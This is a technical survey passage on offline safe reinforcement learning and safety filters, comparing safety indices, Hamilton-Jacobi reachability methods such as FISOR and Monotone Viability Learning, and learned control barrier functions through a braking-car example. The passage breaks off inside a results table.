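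The assumption that step time is negligible also matters. In a small test with steps of 0.01 s, the index jumped well above the threshold partway through the run when the filter used a step length a thousand times too short. With the real step length, the index fell steadily.

Their second theorem therefore allows for a real step length Δt, as long as it stays below a bound that depends on the speed, acceleration and turning limits. It assumes that acceleration and turning rate stay constant within each step, and it widens the zone in which there may be only one obstacle. It also fixes n = 1 and requires

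σ > v_max·Δt and (η₀/Δt + v_max)/k ≤ min(−a_min, a_max),

where η₀ sets how much the index must fall per step. (The first condition is slightly more general in the paper, which uses the fastest possible approach.) If the car can accelerate as hard as it brakes and the designer picks Δt = 0.1 s and η₀ = 0.1, then k must be at least 4.2 and σ more than 2 m. At 20 m/s the threshold moves to just over 88 m, more than twice the 42 m that the car needs.

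The second theorem adds finite-time convergence: a system outside the set returns to it within a limited number of steps. The proof has to exclude the case where a robot circles an obstacle at constant distance, because the required decrease shrinks to zero when the robot moves sideways to the obstacle. An extra routine detects this situation and forces the robot to change speed or turn.

A system that converges can still come to harm on the way back. With k = 4.2, a car 30 m from a wall and moving at 20 m/s can lower its index at every step by braking fully, but it still hits the wall. The theorem suits zones that a robot can enter and leave, such as the "hazards" in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks used to test ISSA.

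In those tests, ISSA filtered the actions of a standard learning agent while it trained. The filtered agent had no violations in any of eight settings and earned on average 95% of the reward of three other safe learning methods. Its lowest reward, in a box-pushing task with four hazards, was 73% of what the unfiltered agent earned. Two of the other methods limited expected cost and kept violating the constraint even with a limit of zero. But unlike any offline learner, ISSA checked actions by running the same simulator that served as the test environment and then restoring the earlier state, so its predictions contained no error.

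### When only a log exists

Part of the method works on a fixed log without a model. Each logged transition contains a state and its successor, so the designer can compute the index of both and mark the transitions that break the rule. If a logged car drives towards the wall at a constant 20 m/s, the index 2 − d + v²/10 marks the step on which the car comes within 42 m of it, two seconds before the first violation. The methods of the previous section can use these marks as cost labels. However, the marks cover only the logged actions, so they do not show which other action would have been permitted at a marked transition.

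The design also needs the actuator limits, which the log may not show. If the drivers never braked harder than 3 m/s², an engineer who reads the limit from the data would choose k = 6.7 for a top speed of 20 m/s, and the threshold would move from 82 m to about 135 m. Overestimating the limit is dangerous, because one faulty reading of 8 m/s² would lead to k = 2.5, which the real brakes can support only up to 12.5 m/s. A manufacturer's specification or a separate brake test is a better source.

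To filter new actions, the controller needs a model of the dynamics fitted to the log, and every guarantee then depends on that model's error. Suppose the model predicts braking at 5 m/s² and the car achieves only 4. With the index 2 − d + v²/10, a car that starts to brake at 42 m and 20 m/s crosses the 2 m line at about 9 m/s. With 2 − d + 4v, the car starts to brake at 82 m. The index still rises above its threshold, which breaks the guarantee, but the car stops after 50 m, well short of the line. A cautious index can therefore keep the car safe despite some model error, but an index on the edge of the kernel leaves no margin for it.

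Wei and Liu design an index for a neural network that predicts the motion. They keep the standard form of the index and choose its parameters with an evolutionary search. The search samples states near the threshold, counts those without a permitted action, and keeps the parameters that leave the fewest such states. If the count reaches zero with a sufficient margin and the samples are dense enough, a lemma guarantees a permitted action in every state near the threshold. The margin depends on the spacing of the samples and on how fast the index and the network can change between them.

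This lemma applies to the network and does not cover the difference between the network and the machine. The exact search for the best permitted action is also slow. It took 0.36 s for a network with 100 hidden units and 0.8 s for one with 200, in which time a car at 20 m/s travels about 7 m and 16 m respectively. *Real-Time Safe Control of Neural Network Dynamic Models with Sound Approximation* (2024) replaces the network's prediction with bounds and chooses the index so that a permitted action exists even for the worst next state within those bounds.

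### A designed index with a Gaussian process model

If the model also estimates its uncertainty, the filter can account for prediction error more directly. *Probabilistic Safeguard for Reinforcement Learning Using Safety Index Guided Gaussian Process Models* (Zhao, He and Liu, 2022) uses a Gaussian process, a regression method that returns a predicted value and an uncertainty that grows with distance from the data. The filter computes the index of the predicted next state and adds a penalty proportional to the uncertainty to get an upper bound. If the predicted index is −1 and the penalty is 1.5, the upper bound is 0.5, and the filter blocks the action for a car below the threshold. If the uncertainty estimate is well calibrated, the true index stays below the upper bound with probability at least 1 − δ.

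The penalty could leave the filter with no permitted action, so the method prescribes the data as well as the index. The designer records one transition from every point of a grid over the state space. The action in each transition must push the system away from danger by more than half of what the best action achieves in the worst state. The designer then computes a sufficient gain k from these records and from constants that limit how fast the dynamics can vary. If the grid proves too coarse, the designer refines it and starts again.

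The researchers tested this on a simulated two-joint arm near a wall, assuming that they knew the constants and that the measurements had no noise. With δ = 1%, the procedure produced 2,516 transitions and a gain of 2.54. With an arbitrary gain of 0.1, many sampled arm states had no permitted action, but with a gain of 2.54 the filter could always find one. The upper bound held throughout simulations of 2,000 steps.

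The theorem is weaker than those results suggest. Under it, an index at or below 0 now will be at or below 0 at the next step with probability 1 − δ. If the risk is 1% per step, adding up the risks leaves no guarantee after 100 steps, which the arm takes in a tenth of a second. The error bounds used in the proof can hold for all states at once, which might support a guarantee for a whole run, but the theorem does not provide one.

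The paper calls its dataset offline because the researchers collected it before training the policy. They chose every state and action in it, which they could not do with a log someone else recorded. For the car, such a log would need to include braking harder than 2.5 m/s² at every combination of distance and speed on the grid. A log from drivers who never brake harder than 2 m/s² would not be enough, even if it covered every distance and speed. The grid also grows quickly with the number of state variables. Two such arms would have eight variables instead of four and need about 6.3 million transitions at the same spacing.

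For larger systems, Zhao and colleagues switched to a deep Gaussian process and gave up the guarantee. Their data came from the first million steps of an ordinary learning agent, about 2.5 hours of running time, which is much closer to a fixed log. In one Safety Gym navigation task, a new agent with this filter had about 1% of the cost rate and 94% of the reward of an unfiltered agent. An earlier filter from Dalal and colleagues fits a linear model to offline data and uses the plain cost function instead of a designed index. Its cost rate was 3% higher than with no filter. Zhao and colleagues attribute this failure to the linear approximation and the lack of an error bound.

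Even in this experiment, only the model came from stored data, and the agent learned its task by interacting with the simulator. The logged steps came from an agent early in its training, which tries many poor actions, whereas a log of careful operators contains few of them. There appear to be few examples that combine a designed index with a model and a policy both learned from a given log, so there is little evidence on how well this works.

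For some systems, designers also cannot write down a formula. In *Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning*, Ravula and Ramesh (2026) plan the movements of a seven-joint arm in a compressed space learned by a neural network. The coordinates of that space have no simple physical meaning, and the researchers call an analytical description of the obstacle boundaries intractable. They instead learned a barrier function from labelled states and simulated movements. The planner succeeded in 75.6% of trials with one fixed obstacle but in only 33.0% with random obstacles. They attribute the drop to distribution shift, because the training movements came from a planner that ignored obstacles and the corrected plans led to states outside those movements.

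## Learning which states can be kept safe

When nobody can write down a formula like the car's braking distance, the log may still have labels for violations. A learner can work back from these to the earlier states that made a violation unavoidable, and so find an invariant safe set. Most methods of this kind only need to know whether each cost is zero and don't need a budget.

### The worst violation still to come

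Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a part of control theory that gives each state a value: the worst violation that still lies ahead if the controller takes the best possible actions. It uses a violation function h(s), which is positive in violating states and zero or negative elsewhere. For the car, h = 2 − d. The optimal value is

V*(s) = min_π max_t h(s_t),

where the maximum covers the present and all future steps. If V*(s) ≤ 0, some policy can avoid violations forever, so these states form the viability kernel. If V*(s) > 0, no policy can. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) describes the benefit: a requirement on every future step becomes a condition on the starting state alone.

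For a car driving towards the wall, full braking keeps the worst violation as small as possible, and that violation occurs when the car stops. The value is therefore 2 − d + v²/10, the same as the hand-designed index whose threshold is the kernel's edge. At 20 m/s, the value is 0 at 42 m from the wall and 12 at 30 m, because a car braking fully from 30 m would stop 12 m past the 2 m line if the wall were not there.

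A learner without the equations of motion can use the relation between a state and its successor:

V(s) = max{h(s), min_a V(s′)}.

The worst violation ahead is the larger of the present violation, h, and the worst violation after the best next action. This equation has many wrong solutions. For example, if a network starts with a value of 100 for every state and h never exceeds 100, both sides equal 100 and training leaves the wrong values unchanged. Fisac and colleagues fixed this in 2019 by adding a discount factor, and offline methods have used their version since.

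### FISOR

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced FISOR, which applies reachability to fixed logs, in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*. An earlier online method trained the safety values, the reward values and the policy together, which made training unstable. FISOR first learns which states are feasible, meaning that some policy can keep them safe, and then trains the policy.

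The benchmark logs contain costs but no function h, so Zheng and colleagues set h = −1 where the cost is 0 and h = 25 where it is positive. They chose 25 because the method worked best when the average predicted value was near 0. A designer can check that average without running the policy. This two-level h does not reflect how serious a violation is, so a car 1 cm inside the 2 m line and a car touching the wall both get 25.

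A cost critic could in principle find the same region, since a state is feasible if its lowest possible future cost is 0. But costs are never negative, so even a small upward error in the critic makes a safe state look unsafe. Reachability values can be positive or negative, so a small error is less likely to change whether a state looks safe. When Zheng and colleagues replaced the reachability value with a cost value in eight robot tasks, reward fell in all of them.

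FISOR trains its safety critic with the discounted update

Q_h(s, a) ← (1 − γ)·h(s) + γ·max{h(s), V_h(s′)}.

With exact values, this update never marks a feasible state as infeasible, because every term stays at or below 0 along a safe course. However, it can mark an infeasible state as feasible. If the best policy can delay a violation by k steps but not avoid it, the value is 26γᵏ − 1. With γ = 0.99, that is about 20 for a violation 20 steps away, but it falls below 0 beyond 324 steps, so FISOR would treat the state as feasible even though a violation is inevitable. At ten steps per second, the limit is about 32 seconds, which is long enough for a car that can stop in four seconds but may be too short for a ship.

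The update also needs V_h(s′), the lowest Q_h over the actions available in s′. To avoid extrapolating to unseen actions, FISOR uses expectile regression, as LSPC does, and fits V_h to the logged actions only, using the loss

L(u) = |τ − 1[u > 0]|·u², with u = Q_h(s, a) − V_h(s).

At τ = 0.5, V_h is the mean of the logged values. At FISOR's setting of 0.9, a logged value below V_h counts nine times as much as one equally far above it, which pulls V_h towards the values of safer actions. As τ approaches 1, V_h approaches the minimum over logged actions. Zheng and colleagues call this form of expectile regression reversed because the usual form, which FISOR uses for its reward critic, approximates a maximum.

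At 0.9, the expectile can still be far from the minimum. Suppose half the logged drivers in some state brake in time, with a value of −1, and the other half commit a violation at the next step, with a value of about 25. The mean is 12 and the expectile is about 1.6, so FISOR rejects the state although half the drivers kept it safe. At least 73% of the logged actions would have to be safe for V_h to fall to 0. If violations had h = 1 instead of 25, about 10% would be enough, but the discounted update would then miss violations more than 68 steps away. The value 25 therefore affects both how far ahead FISOR can detect violations and what share of the logged actions must be safe for it to accept a state. A neural network generalises between neighbouring states, so the boundary it learns will not follow these percentages exactly.

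The policy learns by weighted cloning, in which some logged actions count more than others. Its weights use the reward advantage A_r = Q_r − V_r, which measures how much better an action is than the state's value, and the corresponding safety quantity A_h = Q_h − V_h:

- If V_h(s) ≤ 0, the weight is exp(3·A_r) for actions with Q_h(s, a) ≤ 0, and 0 for all others.
- If V_h(s) > 0, the weight is exp(−5·A_h), and reward no longer matters.

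Inside the feasible region, raising an action's reward advantage by 0.5 multiplies its weight by 4.5, but an unsafe action gets no weight however much reward it earns. Outside the region, a violation is unavoidable, so the policy gives the most weight to the actions with the lowest safety value. With the two-level h, these are the actions that delay the violation longest.

With the two-level h, every action in a violating state has Q_h = 25, whether the car backs away from the wall or drives closer, so with exact values the policy copies the logged drivers. Zheng and colleagues tested the part of the policy that handles infeasible states by setting its weights to 0. In one driving task, cost rose from 0.33 to 5.46 times the limit. But this change also removed every example from those states, so the test does not show how much the special weights contributed beyond ordinary cloning.

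A diffusion model represents the policy. At each step it generates 16 actions, and the controller executes the one with the lowest Q_h. Generating more actions makes the controller more cautious, since reward plays no part in choosing among them.

In theory, a policy that only takes actions with Q_h ≤ 0 never leaves the feasible region, but training can enforce this rule only in logged states. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the argument needs good coverage, meaning that the ratio of the policy's visits to the log's visits must stay below a fixed limit in every state. They also report that FISOR fails to reach zero violations in some tasks, and they expect disturbances to cause difficulty. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) applies the same approach to road vehicles. It combines the discounted update with a similar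 regression, because grid solvers are too slow for realistic vehicle models and nobody can practise emergency manoeuvres by trial and error.

### Removing states step by step

Wang and Zhang object to the discounting itself because it shrinks the values that represent distant violations. If each step multiplies a value by 0.99, the value for a violation 500 steps away shrinks to less than 1% of its original size, and a small fitting error can change its sign. They add that in some formulations, including FISOR's, zero is no longer the exact boundary of the kernel.

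Their method, Monotone Viability Learning, works with sets instead of values. It starts from K₀, the set of states without a violation, and repeats

K_{k+1} = K_k ∩ Pre(K_k).

Pre(K) contains every state from which some action leads into K with probability 1. K_k therefore contains the states from which the system can avoid violations for at least k more steps. The recursion starts from a known set and only removes states, so it has no arbitrary initial guess to correct and needs no discount factor.

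With one-second steps, full braking takes the car from 30 m and 20 m/s to 12.5 m and 15 m/s, with no violation. After another second it is at the wall. The state (30 m, 20 m/s) therefore belongs to K₁, but the recursion removes it at the second step. From 42 m and 20 m/s, full braking takes the car to 24.5, 12, 4.5 and finally 2 m, where it stops. It can stay there forever, so (42 m, 20 m/s) remains in every set.

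The edge of each set at 20 m/s shows how the recursion converges. The last column repeats the calculation for a car that never brakes harder than 2.5 m/s².

| Steps without a violation | Edge, braking up to 5 m/s² | Edge, braking up to 2.5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 m | 2 m |
| 1 | 19.5 m | 20.75 m |
| 2 | 32 m | 37 m |
| 3 | 39.5 m | 50.75 m |
| 4 | 42 m | 62 m |
| 8 | 42 m | 82 m |

An offline learner cannot compute Pre, because it does not know where untried actions lead. Wang and Zhang estimate it from logged transitions. At layer k, a transition gets the target 1 if it contains no violation and its next state belongs to the estimated K_{k−1}, and 0 otherwise. A network estimates p_k(s), the probability that a logged action in state s leads to a target of 1. The state stays in the set if this estimate is at least p_min, which Wang and Zhang set to 0.1. The targets are 0 or 1 at every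 layer, so they do not shrink with distance as discounted values do.

This method also uses an expectile weight with τ = 0.995, which makes positive targets count 199 times as much as negative ones to keep rare safe actions from having too little influence on training. The weight inflates the network's output, so a true probability of 0.1 produces about 0.96. A calibration step on held-out episodes reverses the inflation before the comparison with p_min. Ideally, τ then changes how closely the network fits the rare safe actions without changing which states pass the p_min threshold.

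Wrongly removing a state harms this recursion more than wrongly keeping one. A later layer can still remove a bad state, but a removed state never returns, and its absence can cause the removal of states that lead to it. The method therefore prevents layer k from removing any logged state followed by at least k violation-free transitions in the same episode. Wang and Zhang call these states witnesses. A state followed by 60 such transitions is protected through layer 60.

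Training stops when the share of held-out states that pass every layer has almost stopped falling, or when it reaches a maximum number of layers. The number of layers limits how far ahead the method can detect an unavoidable violation. In the benchmark tests the maximum was 100 layers, so the recursion could not detect one more than 100 steps away. At ten steps per second, the car needs 40 layers before its edge at 20 m/s reaches 42 m.

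Wang and Zhang control the system with a policy cloned from low-cost, high-reward episodes. Two other networks estimate the probability that a proposed action leads into the learned set without a violation, and the controller executes the action if the lower estimate is at least 0.99. Otherwise, it compares the proposed action with nine random variations and picks the one with the lowest predicted cost, without checking that its choice meets the 0.99 threshold. If the cloned policy proposes gentle braking where only full braking would help, all ten candidates may be too gentle. V-OCBF instead filters actions using a learned barrier function and a learned model of the dynamics.

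### What the theorems require

Wang and Zhang's first theorem states that, under the exact recursion, the sets K_k shrink to the viability kernel if three conditions hold. K₀ must include its boundary (for example, d ≥ 2 rather than d > 2). The available actions must lie in a bounded range that includes its end points. Small changes in the state and action must have only small effects on the distribution of next states. The braking car meets all three conditions, but the last may fail for a robot when a small change determines whether it touches an object.

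The second theorem covers learning from a log. Let C be a set of states without violations. The theorem guarantees that the learned set contains all of C, and that at every layer it contains only states that can really avoid violations for that many steps. It assumes, besides the conditions of the first theorem, that:

- The state and action fully determine the next state.
- In every state of C, the logged behaviour has a probability of at least α of taking an action that keeps the system in C.
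- At every layer and in every state still in the set, the estimated probability is at most ε₊ too high and at most ε₋ too low.
- The threshold satisfies ε₊ < p_min ≤ α − ε₋.

With p_min = 0.1, every overestimate must stay below 0.1. If underestimates can reach 0.05, at least 15% of the logged actions in each state of C must keep the system in C. The errors must stay within these bounds in every relevant state, so a small average error on held-out data is not enough.

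The first condition matters because p_k combines the chance in the driver's choice of action with the chance in the action's outcome. Suppose that on an icy stretch every action leads to a crash half the time. The state's success probability is 0.5, so it passes the threshold of 0.1, although no action there is certain to be safe. A driver who gets through by luck could even turn the state into a protected witness. The later check at 0.99 should reject every action on the ice, but only after the car has reached it. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that probabilistic reachability methods can use this framework only with a binary cost.

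Wang and Zhang also assume that the cost label of a transition depends only on the state it leads to. Collisions fit this assumption, but motor torque, the cost that Xu and colleagues used, depends on the action.

### A log of gentle drivers

The condition on logged behaviour limits what any method of this kind can learn. Suppose many drivers in the log brake at 2.5 m/s² when they need to, but none brakes harder. A car at 60 m and 20 m/s could still stop in time with full braking, but no logged action keeps it safe from there, so the recursion removes the state. The remaining recoverable set is d ≥ 2 + v²/5, which requires at least 82 m at 20 m/s. Wang and Zhang call such a set behaviour-supported, meaning that the logged actions are enough to keep the system inside it.

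The threshold p_min can shrink the learned safe set further. If only 5% of the drivers brake at 2.5 m/s² and the rest never exceed 2 m/s², a threshold of 0.1 excludes the harder braking, and the edge moves to 102 m. Lowering the threshold to 0.01 would move the edge back to 82 m but leave less margin for overestimates. In a simulated drone task, raising p_min from 0.005 to 0.2 reduced both cost and reward. At 0.3, reward fell again but cost rose.

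The learned set is smaller than the kernel, but it contains no dangerous states as long as the estimates are good enough. Using the smaller set reduces performance and leaves a car with poor guidance if it ends up between 42 m and 82 m, for instance after a sensor fault. Full braking would save the car, but FISOR and Monotone Viability Learning both treat the state as unrecoverable and have no examples of full braking to copy.

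Logs from drivers who brake fully may still not be enough to recover the whole kernel. At 42 m and 20 m/s, only one action is safe, and the theorem requires that exact action to make up a fixed share of the logged actions. A log in which braking varies smoothly between 0 and 5 m/s² does not meet this condition, because no single braking value has a positive probability.

Both methods also need violations in the log. Without any, FISOR learns a value of −1 everywhere, which probably explains why it failed when Xue and colleagues deleted the unsafe data. In Monotone Viability Learning, every target is 1 if the log has no violations, and the recursion removes nothing.

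### A test against a known kernel

On most tasks nobody knows the true kernel, so researchers can only measure how the final policy behaves. Wang and Zhang therefore also tested their method on a Dubins car, a standard model of a vehicle that moves at constant speed and can only steer. The car has to avoid a circular obstacle. Its state has only three variables, two for position and one for heading, so they could compute an accurate reference kernel on a grid.

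They trained on 200,000 transitions and compared the learned sets with the reference at 60,000 states, half of them drawn from a ring around the obstacle. FISOR used the same log. FVI, a third method, also discounts its values but in theory keeps their signs correct. It needs the true dynamics. Overlap in the table is the number of states in both the learned set and the reference, divided by the number in at least one of them.

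| Method | Overlap with reference | Unsafe states accepted | Safe states rejected | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone Viability Learning | 99.34% | 0.42% | 0.62% | 46 s |
| FISOR | 94.48% | 0.00% | 5.52% | 84 s |
| FVI | 99.07% | 0.21% | 0.91% | 2,985 s |

The overlap weights both kinds of error equally, but a safety engineer would consider accepting an unsafe state worse than rejecting a safe one. Monotone Viability Learning accepted about one unsafe state in 240. FISOR accepted none, but it rejected more of the safe states.

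FISOR errs toward caution, which also weakens the objection to discounting, because discounting alone can only make it accept too many states. Wang and Zhang link this caution to FISOR's zero threshold, but the expectile is a more likely cause. Near the obstacle, most logged steering actions lead to a collision, and an expectile setting of τ = 0.9 may give them too much influence. Wang and Zhang kept the settings from FISOR's original paper, so a higher τ might have closed part of the gap.

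The log also suited the task unusually well. Its starting states covered the whole area, with extra ones near the obstacle, and its steering actions were either uniformly random or at the limits. A car on the edge of the kernel can escape only by steering as hard as possible, and this log contains many examples of such steering, whereas a log of careful drivers would have few. The test shows that, in a deterministic system with three variables, the recursion works when the data meet its assumptions.

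### Budgets above zero

Some tasks allow some cost, so a zero-violation set is too strict for them. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) extends reachability to these tasks by replacing the worst future violation with V_C*(s), the lowest expected discounted cost that any policy can achieve from s. For a budget δ, a state is safe if V_C*(s) ≤ δ, and an action is permitted if Q_C*(s, a) ≤ δ. If the remaining budget is 20, an action whose lowest expected cost is 22 is forbidden, and one whose lowest expected cost is 15 is allowed. A budget of zero gives the viability kernel in theory, but small errors in the cost critic then cause the difficulty that Zheng and colleagues found.

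The remaining budget becomes part of the state. In a deterministic system, the controller updates it as δ′ = (δ − c)/γ. With γ = 0.99, a budget of 20 becomes about 17.2 after a cost of 3. Brahmanage and Kumar prove that a deterministic policy stays within the overall budget if and only if it takes only permitted actions.

This rule can fail when outcomes are random. Suppose the budget is 12, and an action costs nothing now but leads with equal probability to a state with a minimum future cost of 0 or to one with a minimum of 20. Its expected cost is 10, so it is permitted. Without discounting, the exact rule leaves a budget of 12 in both cases, and after the unlucky outcome no action is affordable. Brahmanage and Kumar therefore use a soft rule:

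δ′ = V_C*(s′) + (δ − Q_C*(s, a))/γ.

The new budget is the minimum cost from the next state plus the unused budget, here 2. The new budget is therefore 2 after the lucky outcome and 22 after the unlucky one, an average of 12. The controller always has a permitted action, and the expected cost stays within the original budget. But an unlucky episode receives a larger budget, so the guarantee does not limit the cost of any single episode. The soft rule has a practical advantage over the Constrained Decision Transformer because it updates the budget from the learned critics, so the system does not have to measure costs while it runs.

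To train the policy, Brahmanage and Kumar first fit the cost critics by expectile regression. They then attach a random budget to each logged transition, at least as large as the action's estimated cost, and run an ordinary offline learner on these transitions. One policy can then serve any budget, and training uses every transition. The proofs assume exact critics and a policy that takes only permitted actions. In practice the critics contain errors, and nothing blocks a forbidden action at run time. Brahmanage and Kumar rely on the offline learner to stay close to its training data, and report that they needed no further penalty.

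Average cost stayed within the limit on all 38 benchmark tasks, but there were large differences between runs. On one button-pressing task, the mean was 0.79 times the limit with a standard deviation of 2.10, so some runs must have gone far over the limit.

They also trained a ship controller on about two years of vessel records from the Singapore Strait, with a cost of 1 for coming within 555 m of another ship. In the busiest traffic, the recorded captains came that close in 30% of cases and the learned controller in 26%. The controller reached its destination 88% of the time. Three competing methods had fewer close encounters (11% to 23%) but also reached the destination less often (0% to 73%). The other ships followed their recorded courses and did not react to the controller, whereas real crews would.

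### Flow policies and learned coordinates

Generating 16 actions with a diffusion model at every step may be too slow for a fast machine. In *Safe Flow Q-Learning*, Tayal, Tayal and Prakash (2026) learn a reachability value but clone the logged behaviour with a flow model instead of a diffusion model. The flow model turns random noise into actions along learned paths. They then train a simpler network to produce an action in one pass. They report much shorter delays than diffusion-based methods, but slightly more training.

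Their safety guarantee is probabilistic and comes from conformal prediction, which uses held-out calibration data to bound how often a prediction fails. The bound requires the calibration cases and those seen in deployment to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A new policy that visits different states can break this condition.

*Epigraph-Guided Flow Matching for Safe and Performant Offline Reinforcement Learning* combines safety and performance in one value function. Its epigraph reformulation adds a performance target, which turns the objective into a constraint. In the car example, the question becomes whether the car can reach its destination within a given time without ever crossing the 2 m line. The method uses this value function to reweight the logged behaviour, then fits a flow policy to the reweighted data. FISOR learns safety and reward separately,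 so its safety value does not measure how much reward the car can get while staying safe.

The state may also be hard to describe, as with the seven-joint arm that Ravula and Ramesh control in a learned coordinate space. The earlier planner for this arm used a classifier trained on collision labels. Such a classifier learns only K₀, the states without a collision now, not whether one will follow. The barrier function that replaced it also learns from pairs of successive states. With one fixed obstacle, its success rate was 12 percentage points higher than that of the best of 35 tuned classifiers.

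## Learning a barrier function and filtering actions

A learned safe set can also be used to correct a controller while it runs. The learner fits a barrier function B, which is non-negative on an invariant safe set and limits how fast the system may approach the edge of that set. A safety filter checks each proposed action against this limit and changes the action only if necessary. If the barrier is valid, the filter works with any controller, even one that only imitates the drivers in the log.

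### The barrier condition

The standard theory covers control-affine systems, whose state x moves according to

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u.

Here u is the action, f(x) is the motion without any action, and g(x)u is the effect of the action, which is proportional to u. The braking car fits this form if u is its deceleration, since d falls at the rate v and v falls at the rate u.

Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, call B a barrier function if every state in the region of interest has an available action that satisfies

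Ḃ(x, u) + αB(x) ≥ 0,

where Ḃ = ∇B(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) is the rate at which B changes and α is a positive gain. (Their definition allows any increasing function of B that is zero at zero.) On the edge, where B = 0, the action must stop B from falling. Further inside, B may fall at a rate of up to αB. With α = 1, a car that starts with B = 10 still has at least 10e⁻ᵗ after t seconds, so B never becomes negative. Some older conditions did not let B fall anywhere, which is also safe but stops the car from using any of its margin.

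For the car, we can use B = d − 2 − v²/10, which is the hand-designed index of the kernel with its sign reversed. Its rate of change is Ḃ = −v + uv/5. At a distance of 52 m and a speed of 20 m/s, B = 10, and with α = 1 the condition becomes −20 + 4u + 10 ≥ 0, so the car must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more.

The filter finds the permitted action nearest to the controller's proposal u_ref by solving a quadratic program:

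minimise ‖u − u_ref‖² subject to Ḃ(x, u) + αB(x) ≥ 0.

At 52 m, the filter brakes at 2.5 m/s² if the controller proposes no braking, but changes nothing if the controller proposes braking at 3 m/s². The constraint is linear in u, so a computer can solve the quadratic program at every control step. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) demonstrates the approach on cruise control and lane keeping with limited actuators.

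The gain determines how early the filter intervenes. This table gives the least braking it accepts at 20 m/s, in m/s²:

| Distance | B | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82 m | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 62 m | 20 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 52 m | 10 | 3.75 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 46 m | 4 | 4.5 | 4 | 0 |
| 42 m | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

With perfect brakes and a perfect model, all three gains are safe. With a high gain, the filter intervenes later but must then brake fully within 4 m, so small errors matter more. Ravula and Ramesh varied the equivalent setting for their robot arm, the share of B that the planner may use up in one step. At a share of 0, the filter intervened in 91% of steps and only 56% of plans reached the goal. At a share of 1, 99% reached the goal but only 58% avoided collisions. The best setting for one fixed obstacle was 0.2.

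Ames and colleagues state two theorems about exact barriers. If the controller satisfies the condition everywhere and its actions vary continuously with the state, the system never leaves the set. Conversely, if some controller keeps the system inside a closed and bounded set, the function that defines the set is a barrier on it. Both theorems also require a technical condition on the gradient of B at the edge of the set. Barriers can therefore describe essentially any invariant safe set, but someone still has to find the function. The obvious candidate, B = d − 2, fails because its rate of change is −v however hard the car brakes.

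Under the first theorem, a system pushed outside the set also returns to it, but only if a permitted action exists there too. At 30 m and 20 m/s, B = −12, and the condition requires braking at 8 m/s², which the car cannot do.

### How filtering shifts the data

A filter changes which states the system visits, even if the barrier is exact. Suppose the logged drivers braked at up to 2.5 m/s² and always stopped in time, so they were at least 22 m from the wall whenever they drove at 10 m/s. An engineer fits a dynamics model to this log and adds the exact barrier above with α = 1. If the controller is set to hold 20 m/s, the filter starts to brake 62 m from the wall. When the car has slowed to 10 m/s, it is only about 13 m from the wall and braking at more than 4 m/s². The log contains neither that state nor braking that hard, so the filter now relies on the model's predictions where the model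 had no data.

If the barrier also comes from a network, its values there are extrapolations too. Tabbara and Sibai describe the usual remedy, which is to run the filter, label the new states it reaches, retrain, and repeat until the training states match the visited ones. Standard statistical bounds then apply. An offline learner cannot collect these new runs, which might be unsafe anyway.

The robot arm's poor results with random obstacles illustrate this problem. Ravula and Ramesh found that the average value of B before correction was −0.28 in that test, so the planner was often in states that the network classified as unsafe. Once B is negative, the condition only limits how negative B can be after the next step, so the required correction can be very small.

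### Conservative control barrier functions

Tabbara and Sibai try to prevent this by training the barrier to be low away from the data. Their log contains safe and unsafe trajectories, with a safe or unsafe label on each state. The method, called conservative control barrier functions (CCBF), first fits a control-affine dynamics model to the log and then trains a network B on the sum of six terms:

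- The safe term penalises B if it falls below a small positive margin at a safe state.
- The unsafe term penalises B if it rises above a small negative margin at an unsafe state.
- The ascent term covers transitions into safe states and penalises B if the logged action breaks the barrier condition.
- The descent term covers transitions into unsafe states and penalises B if the logged action satisfies the condition.
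- The smoothness term penalises large differences in B between successive states.
- The conservative term lowers B at states that unlogged actions would reach.

For the last term, the learner draws random actions at each safe state, predicts the next states x′ᵥ with the dynamics model, and penalises their soft maximum,

τ ln Σ exp(B(x′ᵥ)/τ).

With τ = 0.7 and predicted values of 2, 1 and 0, the three values receive about 77%, 18% and 4% of the downward push, so the highest falls fastest. If a predicted state lies close to logged safe states, the safe term pushes its value back up. Nothing raises the value of states far from the data, so B stays low there and the filter treats those states as unsafe. The idea comes from conservative Q-learning, an offline method that lowers the estimated value of unlogged actions.

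Conservative Q-learning also subtracts the value of the logged action, which here would be B(x′) for the logged next state. Minimising that difference would raise B(x′) as well as lower the other values. Tabbara and Sibai want the first five terms to determine B on the logged states, so they detach B(x′), meaning that the software treats it as a constant when it computes the gradient. The formula suggests a further reason for doing this. Although x is safe, x′ may be the first state of a violation, and without detaching, the term would then raise B where the unsafe term lowers it.

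In a navigation task with camera images, cloned controllers collided in 29% of runs when their filters were trained without detaching, which was as often as with no filter. They had no collisions when the filters were trained with detaching. The difference was smaller on other tasks, and one controller did better without detaching.

The labels are a weak point because they describe only the current state. A car at 30 m and 20 m/s would count as safe even though a violation is inevitable. The safe and ascent terms then push B to stay positive until the last step before the 2 m line. The smoothness term works against such a sudden drop, but the training, unlike the recursions in the previous section, does not carry the violation back to the state that made it unavoidable. A designer could label that state unsafe by hand, but would first have to work out the braking distance.

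### Tests of the conservative barrier

The four test tasks mostly avoid this problem. In two of them, an agent moves around a circular obstacle. It can change its velocity instantly, so it can stay safe from any state outside the obstacle. One version gives the agent its position, and the other gives it an overhead image that an autoencoder compresses to four numbers. In the other two tasks, simulated robots called Swimmer and Hopper have to move fast without exceeding a speed limit.

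Tabbara and Sibai compared CCBF with three alternatives: no filter, the same barrier trained without the conservative term, and an in-distribution barrier. The in-distribution barrier treats a state as unsafe if it results from a randomly drawn action that a cloned policy would rarely choose. The navigation figures below are averages over two cloned controllers, and the robot figures are averages over five.

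| Task and measure | No filter | Barrier without conservative term | CCBF | In-distribution barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation by position: collisions | 14.1% | 0% | 0% | 1.7% |
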